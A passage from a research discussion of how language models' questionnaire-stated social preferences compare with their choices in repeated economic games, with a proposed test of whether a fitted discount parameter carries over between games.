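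Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 questionnaire tests of social and environmental preferences, but these involved one-off decisions without delayed rewards, so they didn't measure discounting. Models without a persona valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own in the tests. In the games, they put almost all the weight on their own payoff, and in last rounds they earned more for themselves than the tests predicted. Discounting can't explain the last-round mismatch, because no rounds follow. Some questionnaire preferences therefore fail to carry over to games, but we still don't know whether a discount rate for dated payments would carry over better.

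A more specific test would compare two versions of the transferred model, one that keeps the γ fitted in the first game and one that sets γ to 1 and refits the other parameters to the same choices. If the first version predicted choices in the second game better, especially choices that affect later rounds, that would be evidence that γ itself had carried over. The test would also need several wordings of each prompt, because Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game and one version of each persona.
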